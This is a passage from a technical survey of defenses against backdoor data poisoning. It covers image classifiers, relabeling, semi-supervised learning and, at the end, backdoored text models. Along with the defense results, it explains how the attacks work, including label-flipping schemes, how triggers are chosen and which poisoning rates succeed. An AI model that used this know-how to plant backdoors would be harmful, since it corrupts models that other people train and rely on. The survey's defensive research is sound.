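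Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures on images of trucks that had one altered pixel and the label "deer". With 250 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 88% after spectral signatures and 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125, spectral signatures raised the success rate from 63% without a defense to 83%, having deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones in place.

When FLIP changed 1,500 labels, SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 1.7% and raised clean accuracy from 89.9% to 91.5%. Jha and colleagues therefore recommend SPECTRE even to defenders who collected all the images themselves.

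### The same check on different features

Dey and Islam asked whether the other defenses fail because the statistical test is too weak or because the features come from a network that has already fitted the wrong labels. Jha and colleagues had observed that the representations of the relabeled images gradually merge with those of the target class during training. A test for images far from their assigned class would then detect few of the relabeled ones.

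To separate the two explanations, Dey and Islam kept the labels and the tests fixed and changed only the features. On CIFAR-10 with 1,500 changed labels, FLIP succeeded 99.7% of the time for trucks and deer and 94.7% of the time for dogs and cats. The defender in these experiments has no trusted data and doesn't know which classes are involved.

One test compares an image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbors. For image $i$, the score is the share of the $k$ images with the most similar features that have a different label:

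$$d(i)=\frac{\text{number of neighbors } j \text{ with } \tilde y_j\neq\tilde y_i}{k}.$$

Suppose 17 of the 20 nearest neighbors of a dog image are labeled "dog" and three are labeled "cat". The score is 0.15 if the image itself is labeled "dog" and 0.85 if it is labeled "cat".

The other test compares the image with a prototype of each class. The prototype is the average feature vector of all images with that label, scaled to length one. Let $s_c(i)$ be the similarity between image $i$ and the prototype of class $c$, meaning the inner product of the prototype and the image's own feature vector, also of length one. The score is

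$$p(i)=\max_c s_c(i)-s_{\tilde y_i}(i),$$

which measures how much better the best-matching class fits than the assigned one. If a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to the dog prototype and 0.6 to the cat prototype, it scores 0.2 with the label "cat" and zero with the label "dog". The prototypes come from the suspect labels, so they are slightly off. In the dog-to-cat attack, nearly a quarter of the images with the label "cat" are poisons. A trimmed version of the test reduces this error by dropping the 20% of each class that lies farthest from a first estimate of the prototype and then computing the prototype again.

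On dog-to-cat, the neighbor check had an AUROC of 0.546 when it used the poisoned network's features, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the same labels, it scored 0.967 when it used features from DINOv2, a public image network trained on web images without labels.

That result alone could mean that DINOv2 has better features than a small network trained on 50,000 images. So Dey and Islam also trained the small network on the correct labels, which a real defender could not do. With that network's features, the neighbor check scored 0.995. The small network's features therefore work very well for finding wrong labels, as long as the network hasn't fitted those labels.

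The next table gives the AUPRC, which depends more on the top of the ranking. It is roughly the share of poisons among the images ranked at or above each poison, averaged over all poisons. A random ranking would score about 0.03.

| Source of the features | Neighbor check, truck-to-deer | Neighbor check, dog-to-cat | Trimmed prototype, truck-to-deer | Trimmed prototype, dog-to-cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
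| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Network trained on the correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No test works in the first row, so changing the features matters far more there than changing the test. On the frozen features, the choice of test also matters a good deal, and the prototype check clearly works best, probably because the poisons are concentrated. FLIP relabeled 1,416 of the 5,000 dogs, or 28%, so a relabeled dog is likely to have several other relabeled dogs among its 20 neighbors, and their labels agree with its own. A prototype averages over thousands of images, so it mostly reflects the correctly labeled majority.

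Premise 2 therefore depends on what the judging model has trained on, just as it does for triggered attacks.

### Ranking by the network's own loss

A defender who has already trained a network on the suspect data can compute its loss on every training image with little extra computation. Dey and Islam also tried this and got an AUROC of 0.893 on truck-to-deer and 0.757 on dog-to-cat, so the poisoned examples did tend to have a higher loss than the clean ones. This is consistent with the idea that a network has to memorize these labels one by one because it has no trigger to predict them from.

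The ranking was still close to useless as a filter. To catch 90% of the poisons, the defender would have to delete 14,382 clean images on truck-to-deer and 29,393 on dog-to-cat, the latter more than half of the training set. The trimmed prototype check on frozen features would catch the same share while deleting 69 and 2,082 clean images, respectively. Even an AUROC of 0.893 is too low here because there are 32 clean images for every poison, so a small share of clean images with a high loss is still a large number. Premise 2 holds weakly here, and premise 3 fails.

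These figures aren't enough to predict how trimmed loss would perform against FLIP, because Dey and Islam used a fully trained network. Shen and Sanghavi stop training early, when the gap in loss should be larger.

### When a better score leaves a worse model

The next experiment tests premise 4 directly. Dey and Islam used several checks to delete the same number of images each (2,981 on truck-to-deer and 2,728 on dog-to-cat), then trained a new network on the images each check kept. All the checks used the DINOv2 features. Confident learning used predictions from cross-validation on those features, which avoids the most obvious weakness in Zhu and colleagues' test.

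| Check | AUPRC, truck-to-deer | Attack success, truck-to-deer | AUROC, dog-to-cat | AUPRC, dog-to-cat | Attack success, dog-to-cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 0.584 | 51.3% | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Neighbor | 0.614 | 8.6% | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbor, weighted by similarity | 0.630 | 11.4% | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototype | 0.968 | 0.4% | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
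| Trimmed prototype | 0.976 | 0.2% | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

On dog-to-cat, the two prototype checks have the lowest AUROC but leave by far the weakest backdoor. A defender who chose by AUROC would pick the similarity-weighted neighbor check, which leaves an attack that succeeds more than twice as often.

For example, suppose a dataset contains 1,500 poisons and 48,500 clean images, and the defender deletes the 2,728 images ranked most suspicious. Detector A ranks 1,200 of the poisons above every clean image, but ranks the other 300 below a quarter of the clean images. Detector B ranks all 1,500 poisons together, just below the top 4% of the clean images.

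| | AUROC | AUPRC | Poisons deleted | Poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Detector B | 0.96 | 0.26 | 788 | 712 |

Detector B has the better AUROC because it ranks none of the poisons far down the list. But the top 4% amounts to 1,940 clean images, which take up most of B's deletions. Moving poisons from the middle of the ranking to the top tenth raises AUROC a lot, although the filter would keep them in either position.

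AUPRC is a better guide, but it can also mislead. On truck-to-deer, confident learning and the neighbor check have almost the same AUPRC, yet the attack success rate after retraining is 51.3% with confident learning and 8.6% with the neighbor check. This may be partly because AUPRC averages over the whole ranking, while the attack's success depends on how many poisons are left below the cutoff. The neighbor check caught 91.3% of the poisons on truck-to-deer, leaving about 130. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, 150 changed labels gave an attack success rate of 12.4%, so 8.6% is about what one would expect. By the same comparison, confident learning's 51.3% corresponds to nearly 300 surviving poisons.

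Which poisons survive filtering also matters. Jha and colleagues found that changing the labels with the highest scores from step 3 produces a much stronger attack than changing labels at random, so some changed labels contribute far more to the backdoor than others. If a detection score counts all poisons equally, a filter could score well by catching the labels that contribute little, yet miss the ones that contribute most and leave a working backdoor.

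Some of the reversals in the table are too small to mean much. On dog-to-cat, the trimmed prototype check has a higher AUPRC than the plain version but a slightly worse result, 25.7% against 23.0%. When Dey and Islam trained three networks after trimmed prototype filtering, the average was 24.3% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the two versions may be equally good. The gap between confident learning and the prototype checks, at more than 40 points, is much larger than this variation.

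Confident learning does badly even on frozen features that never depended on the suspect labels, because the classifier that turns those features into probabilities is still trained on those labels. When Jha and colleagues froze a large pretrained network and trained only its final layer, with 1,500 labels changed, the backdoor still worked 40% of the time. A prototype is also computed from the suspect labels, but it is only an average, so it can fit them much less closely.

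Detection can also fail to protect a model when the attack adds triggers to images. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) presents a detector for triggered images and reports that retraining without the flagged images reduced the success rate of most attacks to about 0.5% or less, but WaNet and Blend kept a high success rate on some datasets.

### What SPECTRE costs

Since SPECTRE already stops FLIP on truck-to-deer, the case for a frozen encoder depends on each defense's drawbacks and how well it works on harder classes. Dey and Islam reimplemented SPECTRE, let it delete 20% of every class, and averaged the results over three training runs.

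| Attack | Defense | Images deleted | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer | None | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Truck-to-deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Truck-to-deer | Trimmed prototype | 2,981 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Dog-to-cat | None | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dog-to-cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Dog-to-cat | Trimmed prototype | 2,728 | 24.3% | 91.9% |

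The prototype check does better on every measure. On truck-to-deer, its clean accuracy is within half a point of the 92.6% that the network reaches with all labels correct. A real defender could also set the number of deletions the same way, because it is the number of images for which more than half of the 20 nearest neighbors have a different label and doesn't depend on knowing how many poisons there are.

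The comparison is probably too hard on SPECTRE. Dey and Islam deleted examples from every class because SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. On the dog-to-cat attack, when they used a single cutoff for the whole dataset, 2,372 of the 2,728 deletions fell outside the class "cat" and the filter caught only 23% of the poisons. With all of the deletions inside that class, it caught 80.5%. Dey and Islam assume that no defender knows the target class, but Hayase and colleagues included a step for finding it, which runs the algorithm on each class and picks the one with the most extreme scores. This step picked the correct class in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

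Those tests all used triggered images, so the step might not work on FLIP. If it does, SPECTRE becomes a serious alternative to the prototype check. Given the target class, SPECTRE catches 83% of the dog-to-cat poisons and loses 1,739 clean images, while the prototype check catches 90% and loses 2,082. SPECTRE would still miss any poisons with labels other than the target class, which are about a fifth of the truck-to-deer poisons.

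Dey and Islam tried SPECTRE's kind of test on frozen features, using clustering, and on dog-to-cat it did much worse than on the poisoned network's features. Within the target class, the AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's frozen features, far worse than guessing. Clustering looks for an unusual group within a class rather than comparing each image with its label, and training on the poisoned labels creates such a group. The advantage of frozen features therefore applies to tests that compare each image with its assigned label.

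The frozen encoder also takes less computing time. Running DINOv2 on all 50,000 images took about 8% as long as training the network once, and scoring the images took a fraction of a second. SPECTRE requires training one network on the suspect data before filtering and another afterward, which doubles the training time.

### Why some class pairs are harder

The prototype check removed the backdoor completely on one pair of classes and left about a quarter of it on another. Dey and Islam looked for an explanation in the images. For every dog image, they computed the neighbor score it would get if its label changed to "cat". The score was 0.5 or lower for 265 of them, because at least half of their nearest neighbors are cats, so an attacker could relabel these images without raising suspicion. No truck image would score that low if it were relabeled "deer".

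| Attack | Images that could pass | AUPRC, trimmed prototype | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car-to-truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat-to-dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog-to-cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Detection gets worse as the number of such images grows, but the attack success rate after retraining hardly differs between the last three rows. The count seems only to separate pairs where the check works completely from pairs where it works partly. Even this distinction is based on only one pair with a count of zero.

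The four pairs are not typical of CIFAR-10. Of the 90 possible pairs, 29 have a count of zero, and the three hard pairs in the table are among the four with the highest counts. Many other pairs may therefore be easier to protect than dogs and cats, but a defender can't calculate the counts for a suspect dataset because the calculation uses the correct labels. Part of the remaining 24.3% for dogs and cats is ordinary confusion, since the baseline for that pair is 6.1%.

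### Other attacks and other data

All these results come from one network architecture, one dataset and one trigger, the wave pattern. Dey and Islam also tried FLIP with a small corner patch, but it succeeded only 32% of the time, compared with 99.9% in Jha and colleagues' paper. This may be because Dey and Islam placed the patch in only one corner, while Jha and colleagues placed it in all four.

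*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes another way to choose which labels to change, based on a feature that some training images already have. The attacker computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a 3-by-3 corner of each image, using random weights, and gives the 5% of images with the highest sums the same wrong label, the target class. The network learns to associate that corner pattern with the target class, and the attacker can later produce the pattern by slightly changing nine pixels. On CIFAR-10, the trained network assigned the target class to 90% of the test images that naturally had the pattern and 48% of those that the attacker had modified.

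The paper tested no defenses. Unlike in FLIP, the trigger is present in the training images, so a network can use it to predict the wrong labels. Methods that look for high loss may therefore miss these images, as they can with a stamped patch. A check on frozen features should be less affected, because the corner of a photograph has little influence on which other images the photograph resembles.

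Xu and colleagues also tested their label-only attack, which had defeated confident learning, against five methods for training on noisy labels, including self-paced learning and bootstrapping. They attribute the methods' poor results to the assumption that label errors are random, when the attack's wrong labels follow a consistent pattern that the network learns.

Papers in this field often rely on CIFAR-10. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers, found that 73% of backdoor defenses had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In its own experiments, methods that worked on MNIST often failed on ImageNet.

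CIFAR-10 is an especially favorable test for a defense based on DINOv2. A nearest-neighbor classifier on DINOv2's features gets 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images right, so the encoder separates the ten classes better than the network it is supposed to protect. DINOv2 learned from web images, which include plenty of cats and trucks. Dey and Islam point out that medical or satellite images might not form such clear groups, and they did not test any.

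Their training sets also contained no added honest mistakes, which would use up some of the deletions, as they would with trimmed loss.

Deletion is also the only remedy Dey and Islam tried. It wastes data when an attack changes only labels, because every image the filter removes is a genuine photograph that would be useful again with the right label.

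## Relabeling instead of deleting

A defender can keep a suspicious image in the training set instead of deleting it, either with a new label or with no label. In a label-only backdoor, correcting the label restores a genuine training example. Correcting the label of a triggered image can also counteract the backdoor, provided that the new label comes from a model that has not learned the trigger.

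### Five hundred stamped dogs

Suppose an attacker plants 500 stamped dogs labeled "cat" and the defender identifies 400 of them. What the next network learns about the patch depends on what happens to those 400:

| Treatment of the 400 suspects | Stamped dogs labeled "cat" | Stamped dogs labeled "dog" | Share labeled "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| Deleted | 100 | 0 | 100% |
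| Relabeled by a model that ignores the patch | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Relabeled by a model that has learned the patch | 467 | 33 | 93% |

The last row assumes that the model predicts "cat" for 91.8% of stamped dogs, the attack success rate that Zhu and colleagues measured for BadNets with 450 poisons.

Deletion makes the patch rarer but leaves it a perfect predictor of "cat". After correct relabeling, the patch appears with "dog" four times as often as with "cat". In the earlier linear illustration, all stamped dogs have identical features, so the classifier must give them all the same prediction. The loss is lowest when it assigns "cat" a 20% probability, so it still classifies stamped dogs as dogs. By this reasoning, the defender has to correct more than half of the poisons. A deep network could instead memorize the 100 stamped dogs still labeled "cat", but then relying on the patch would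 do little to reduce its loss.

The new label doesn't have to be right. Relabeling a patched dog image as "horse" also contradicts the link between the patch and "cat", although it makes the network slightly worse at recognizing ordinary dogs.

The result in the last row can occur when the defender uses one signal to find the poisons and another to relabel them. For example, a defender might flag images with suspiciously low loss, then relabel them with the same network's predictions. The loss is low because the network predicts "cat", so almost all of the flagged images get "cat" again. That leaves more than four times as many working poisons as deletion would.

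Whether 100 survivors are enough to plant a backdoor depends on the trigger. In *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) planted 1,000 BadNets poisons in CIFAR-10, and their filter missed 32. Those 32 made up less than 0.1% of the remaining data, yet the attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time. When they also relabeled some of the rejected images, the success rate fell to 4.2%. Other attacks, such as FLIP, need more poisons, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't assume that 100 survivors are harmless.

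### Learning features without labels

The defender still needs a source of new labels that the patch has not influenced. One solution is to train a network on the suspect images after removing all their labels. Wang, Karami and colleagues do this with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, meaning that it derives its training signal from the images themselves. SimCLR makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by randomly cropping, flipping and recoloring it. It then trains the network to give the two copies similar feature vectors. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of one copy and $z_{\alpha(i)}$ that of its partner, the loss for that copy is

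$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_{\alpha(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when partners become more alike and when copies of different images become less alike.

The label "cat" does not appear in this formula. In ordinary training, a feature that detects the patch lowers the loss on every stamped dog because it predicts the assigned label. In SimCLR, that feature can help only when the patch is visible in both copies, and random cropping often removes it from at least one. Even when both copies show the patch, the feature can't distinguish one stamped dog from another. Fur, ears and posture are more useful, so a stamped dog ends up close to other dogs.

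The defender reintroduces the labels only after freezing the features. A simple classifier trained on those features can't learn to associate the patch with "cat" if the features contain little information about the patch. Dey and Islam's frozen encoder offers similar protection, but it learned its features from other images.

Leaving out the labels makes the usual attack much harder, but it doesn't make the features safe in general. The protection is weaker against a trigger that covers the whole image, because the pattern survives cropping and SimCLR has more opportunity to learn it. Attackers can also target self-supervised training directly. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) presents a defense that pastes a randomly chosen candidate trigger onto a copy of every training image, trains a classifier to tell these copies from the originals, and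 removes every original that the classifier flags.

### Filtering and relabeling

The full cleansing procedure has five steps:

1. Train a SimCLR network on all the images, without labels, for 1,000 epochs.
2. For each image, find the most common label among its 2,500 nearest neighbors, half the size of a CIFAR-10 class. Accept the image if its own label is the same.
3. Use the share of neighbors that have the most common label as a measure of confidence. Set a threshold at the 80th percentile of the accepted images' confidence.
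4. Give each rejected image its neighbors' label if its confidence is above the threshold, and delete it otherwise.
5. Train a new classifier on the resulting dataset.

A second version replaces the vote in step 2 with a score for each class, based on how similar the image is to all the images with that label. The two versions work about equally well.

Wang, Karami and colleagues also tested the steps separately on the 1,000 BadNets poisons:

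| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| Filter only | 68.9% | 91.9% |
| Relabel only | 79.8% | 94.1% |
| Filter and relabel | 4.2% | 92.4% |

Relabeling alone did poorly, probably because of the strict threshold. If confidence varies among stamped images as it does among ordinary ones, only about 200 of them, a fifth, would get a new label. The other 800 or so would keep the attacker's label and outnumber the corrected images four to one. With the filter, only 32 keep the attacker's label, so the corrected images outnumber them about six to one. These are rough estimates, but they are consistent with the calculation for the 500 dogs.

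The filter also rejects 11% of the clean images, or about 5,400. The procedure then assigns some of them the wrong label, because their neighbors indicate the wrong class with high confidence. On a dataset without poisons, the procedure lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7%.

The quality of the features matters too. Wang, Karami and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, which also needs no labels and learns to compress and reconstruct images. The filter then accepted only 22% of the clean images, and the final accuracy was 51%, apparently because learning to reconstruct pixels does not group images by what they show.

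### Decoupled training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, start from the same kind of features but never assign a permanent new label to any image. Their method has three stages:

1. Train the network with SimCLR on all the images, without labels, for 100 epochs.
2. Freeze everything except the final layers and train those on all the labels for ten epochs. Treat the half of the images with the lowest loss as credible.
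3. Train the whole network on the credible images with their labels and on the other half without labels. Choose the credible half again after every epoch.

The second stage uses a loss from research on noisy labels, called symmetric cross-entropy. It adds to the usual loss the reverse cross-entropy that HARVEY uses. With Huang and colleagues' weights, an example whose label has probability $p$ has the loss

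$$-0.1\log p + C\,(1-p).$$

When $p$ is close to zero, a small change in the network's weights hardly affects the second term. A stamped dog image labeled "cat" therefore has less influence on the classifier than under ordinary cross-entropy, and its loss stays high. Huang and colleagues planted 2,500 BadNets-poisoned images in CIFAR-10, and the second stage kept 25,000 images, only eight of them poisoned.

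The third stage uses MixMatch, a method for semi-supervised learning, which trains on labeled and unlabeled data together. MixMatch averages the network's predictions on several altered copies of an unlabeled image and then sharpens the average. If the average probability of class $c$ is $p_c$, the new target for that class is

$$q_c=\frac{p_c^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

With $T=0.5$, as in these experiments, sharpening turns an average prediction of 70% "dog" and 30% "cat" into 84% and 16%. The network trains toward this target, so a stamped dog without a label in effect gets the label "dog". But if the network has started to learn the patch and predicts 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", the target becomes 69% "cat" and 31% "dog". Using suspects without labels is a gradual form of relabeling and can go wrong in the same way. DivideMix carries more of this risk because its networks train on all the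 labels from the start.

An experiment with variants of the method shows how much the first stage contributes. The target class was "cat", and clean accuracy is for the BadNets attack:

| Version | BadNets success | Blended success | WaNet success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 94.9% |
| All stages, but with features learned from the labels | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 93.7% |
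| Stages 1 and 2, ordinary cross-entropy | 5.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 82.3% |
| Stages 1 and 2, symmetric cross-entropy | 5.1% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 82.3% |
| Same, then final layers retrained on the credible half | 4.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 78.9% |
| All stages | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 92.4% |

The rest of the defense achieves nothing if the features are learned from the labels, because the poisons already have a low loss and pass the filter. Using SimCLR features removes most of the backdoor before any filtering. Some of the remaining 5–12% is probably ordinary error, since a network that is 82% accurate will mistake some images for cats even without a backdoor.

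The last stage raised clean accuracy from 79% to 92%. This gain can't all come from the unlabeled images, because the last stage also trains the whole network, while the version above it adjusts only the final layers. On CIFAR-10, the complete method lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. On 30 classes from ImageNet, it kept the success rates of all three attacks below 0.4% with almost no change in accuracy.

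### When the two methods disagree

Wang, Karami and colleagues ran both methods on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 poisoned images for each of the first three attacks and 5,000 for WaNet. The "additive" attack very slightly changes alternate pixels in a chessboard pattern.

| Attack | Success, no defense | Success, filter and relabel | Success, decoupled training | Accuracy, filter and relabel | Accuracy, decoupled training |
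|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 99.9% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| BadNets | 98.4% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| WaNet | 67.6% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% |

Decoupled training did slightly better at these rates. But when the number of additive poisons increased, the attack success rate against it came close to 100%, while filtering and relabeling still worked with 10% of the training set poisoned.

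They suspect that repeated filtering is the cause, since the network can learn the trigger from a few poisoned samples in the credible half, and more then get in after the next epoch. Their own method filters only once, on frozen features. The chessboard pattern may also be an unusually hard case for decoupled training, because it covers the whole image and cropping can't remove it.

Huang and colleagues report that their method still prevented backdoors at a poisoning rate of 20%, but they did not test the additive attack, so the two results are compatible. The collapse is a reason to be careful with any defense that keeps using the network being trained to choose the training data.

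### How much trusted data is needed

Neither method requires trusted images, but many other defenses do. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier methods that need between 100 and 10,000 verified images for CIFAR-10. Its method uses 22 by default: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

SAGE gets by with so few because it doesn't train anything on them. It first trains a feature network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs in 100 classes, so that images of the same class have similar features. It then compares every suspect image with the verified ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, the estimated probability that $i$ is a poison is

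$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})}.$$

SAGE deletes the image if this estimate is at least 0.5. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons, 0.7 to two of the clean images and almost zero to the rest. The estimate is then 0.79. If the similarity to the two clean images were also 0.8, the estimate would be 0.5, so the method depends on small differences in the features.

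Han, Atefi and colleagues tested SAGE on four clean-label backdoor attacks, each with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell from 91% to 13% for Narcissus, but only from 94% to 46% for the most resistant attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.9%. Relabeling would not have helped in these tests because the labels were already correct.

Mislabeled poisons would be difficult for SAGE in a different way, because it compares only images and ignores their assigned classes. A stamped dog looks almost identical to an ordinary dog, so a network trained to group images by class is unlikely to separate them. In the running example, SAGE might therefore delete many ordinary dogs or miss the stamped ones. Checking the labels would easily tell them apart, because the stamped dogs are labeled "cat".

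The figure of 22 also leaves out the work of finding two poisons. If 1% of the images are poisons, an inspector who draws images at random has to check about 200 to come across two. Professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed over 86% of clean-label poisons, which altered the image but kept its label. At that rate, the inspector would need more than 1,400 checks to confirm two poisons. The annotators missed 10.8% of mislabeled poisons, so confirming two of those would take about 225 checks.

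SAGE's results also depend on how the clean images are chosen. When Han, Atefi and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean images is poisoned, which could have a large effect when there are only two per class.

### Backdoors through unlabeled images

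Removing a label does not necessarily make an image safe. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors in five semi-supervised methods by poisoning only the unlabeled images. Decoupled training uses one of these methods, MixMatch, in its last stage.

The attack adds a faint, repeating grid to unlabeled images of the target class, such as real cats. The network first learns what cats look like from clean labeled images. Once it recognizes the cats in the images with the grid, it labels them "cat" and trains on those labels. Every image with the grid now has the same label, and the grid is easier to learn than the appearance of a cat, so the network comes to rely on the grid.

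With 100 poisons in CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the training set, the attack succeeded against MixMatch 96.8% of the time. Against the other four methods, the rate was between 81.5% and 88.1%, and one of those attacks used only 50 poisons. Clean accuracy barely changed. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) also backdoors semi-supervised training through unlabeled images and likewise identifies the network's guessed labels for the poisons as the key to the attack.

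The stamped dogs of the running example don't meet the attack's strict requirements. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that triggered images from other classes failed completely, because the network did not reliably guess the target class for them. The network is likely to label an unlabeled stamped dog "dog", which contradicts the backdoor. Small patches did poorly even on images of the target class, because semi-supervised training randomly alters images and often removes the patch. Against MixMatch, a patch succeeded only 15.3% of the time. The objection therefore does not undermine decoupled training as a defense against ordinary patch attacks with wrong labels.

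If the attacker stamps a grid on real cat images, relabeling has nothing to correct. The images end up labeled "cat" whether decoupled training puts them in the credible half or the unlabeled half. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test decoupled training. Its SimCLR stage might offer some protection, but the last stage trains the whole network, which could still learn to associate the grid with "cat".

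Existing backdoor defenses helped little against this attack. With Anti-Backdoor Learning, the attack's success rate was 89.3% for one of the methods, compared with 88.1% without a defense. The strong random alterations kept the loss of unlabeled poisons close to that of unlabeled clean images, so the loss did not fall fast enough to reveal the poisons.

Two later papers propose defenses designed for unlabeled data. In *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024) alter every unlabeled image before training. They use a mathematical transform to split the image into coarse and fine patterns, then erase, replace or disturb the finest ones, where a repeating grid is concentrated. They report that attack success fell from 99.78% to 0%, with a slight loss of accuracy.

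*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) combines three changes. The method blurs the images, blends unlabeled images with labeled ones so that the trigger appears with many classes, and starts training by teaching the network which classes an unlabeled image does not belong to. This last change, called complementary learning, is meant to keep the network from directly associating the trigger with one class. Together, the changes reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%.

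Each change lowers accuracy by a different amount. Against the grid attack on CIFAR-10, complementary learning alone reduced the attack success rate from 93.8% to 1.2%, but accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.4%. Blurring alone left an attack success rate of 8.9% and an accuracy of 92.6%. All three changes together gave an attack success rate of 2.5% and an accuracy of 93.4%. On CIFAR-100, where blurring destroys more of the detail needed to tell classes apart, the combination lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 65.4%.

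Blurring and removing fine patterns work because the known attacks use fine, repeating triggers. A slow wave across the whole image, like the one in the FLIP experiments, might survive both. Complementary learning doesn't depend on the trigger's shape, so it may be more general, but it needs clean labels. Both papers assume the small labeled set is trustworthy, whereas decoupled training has to choose its labeled half from the suspect data.

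## Filtering text, instruction and preference data

Language models can also have backdoors, triggered by a word, a topic or a type of sentence. The case for label cleaning is the same in text classification as it is for images, because each example has one of a few labels and the poisoned examples are mislabeled. Label cleaning is harder to justify when a model learns from written answers, which can be wrong in many ways, or from people's preferences between two answers, which may have no correct label.

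### A small network that absorbs the trigger

Suppose an attacker inserts the meaningless word "cf" into negative film reviews and labels them "positive". *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Denoised Product of Experts, a method that keeps these reviews in the training set but is meant to stop the final model from learning to associate "cf" with the positive label. It trains the main model, a full language model, together with a small network that consists of only the first few layers of such a model. The method assumes that a trigger is easier to learn than the task, so the small network should learn the trigger and little else.

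If $p$ is the main network's prediction and $b$ the small network's, training uses the loss of the combined prediction

$$\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}(\log p+\beta\log b),$$

where $\beta$ sets the small network's influence. Take $\beta=1$ and a poisoned review for which the main network gives "positive" a probability of 10% and the small network 98%. The combined probability is 84%. The loss is then only 0.17, compared with 2.3 for the main network alone, and the main network gets about a sixth of the push toward "positive" that it would otherwise get. On a clean review the small network should be undecided, so the main network learns as usual. The defender discards the small network after training.

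The mislabeled examples still push the model somewhat toward the wrong label, so Liu and colleagues add a technique from research on label noise. They tried four techniques, including the symmetric cross-entropy that Huang and colleagues used on images. R-Drop, the one in the table below, runs each example through the network twice with different random parts switched off and penalizes differences between the two predictions.

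The tests used four attacks, triggered by rare words, a fixed sentence, a paraphrase that gives every poisoned text the same grammatical structure, or a mixture of all three. The poisoning rate was 5% for the first two and 20% for the others. The datasets were film reviews (SST-2), tweets that may be offensive (OffensEval) and news stories on four topics (AG News). The main network was BERT, a language model from 2018. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the four attacks.

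| Dataset | No defense | Two networks only | Two networks and R-Drop | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.6% | 21.4% | 13.6% | 19.7% |
| OffensEval | 99.3% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| AG News | 99.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

The pair of networks provides most of the protection. On OffensEval and AG News, R-Drop's clearest benefit was raising clean accuracy by about two percentage points. None of the four noise techniques was best in every case. For example, against the grammatical trigger on AG News, the attack success rate was 0.05% with label smoothing, which mixes a little of every class into each label, and 11.3% with R-Drop.

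The method's settings can also be chosen without clean data, which was a problem for trimmed loss. Liu and colleagues treat an example as probably poisoned if the small network predicts its label with near certainty and the main network gives that label a low probability. They treat examples with the reverse pattern as probably clean. They then choose settings for which the main network predicts the labels of the probably clean examples but not those of the probably poisoned ones.

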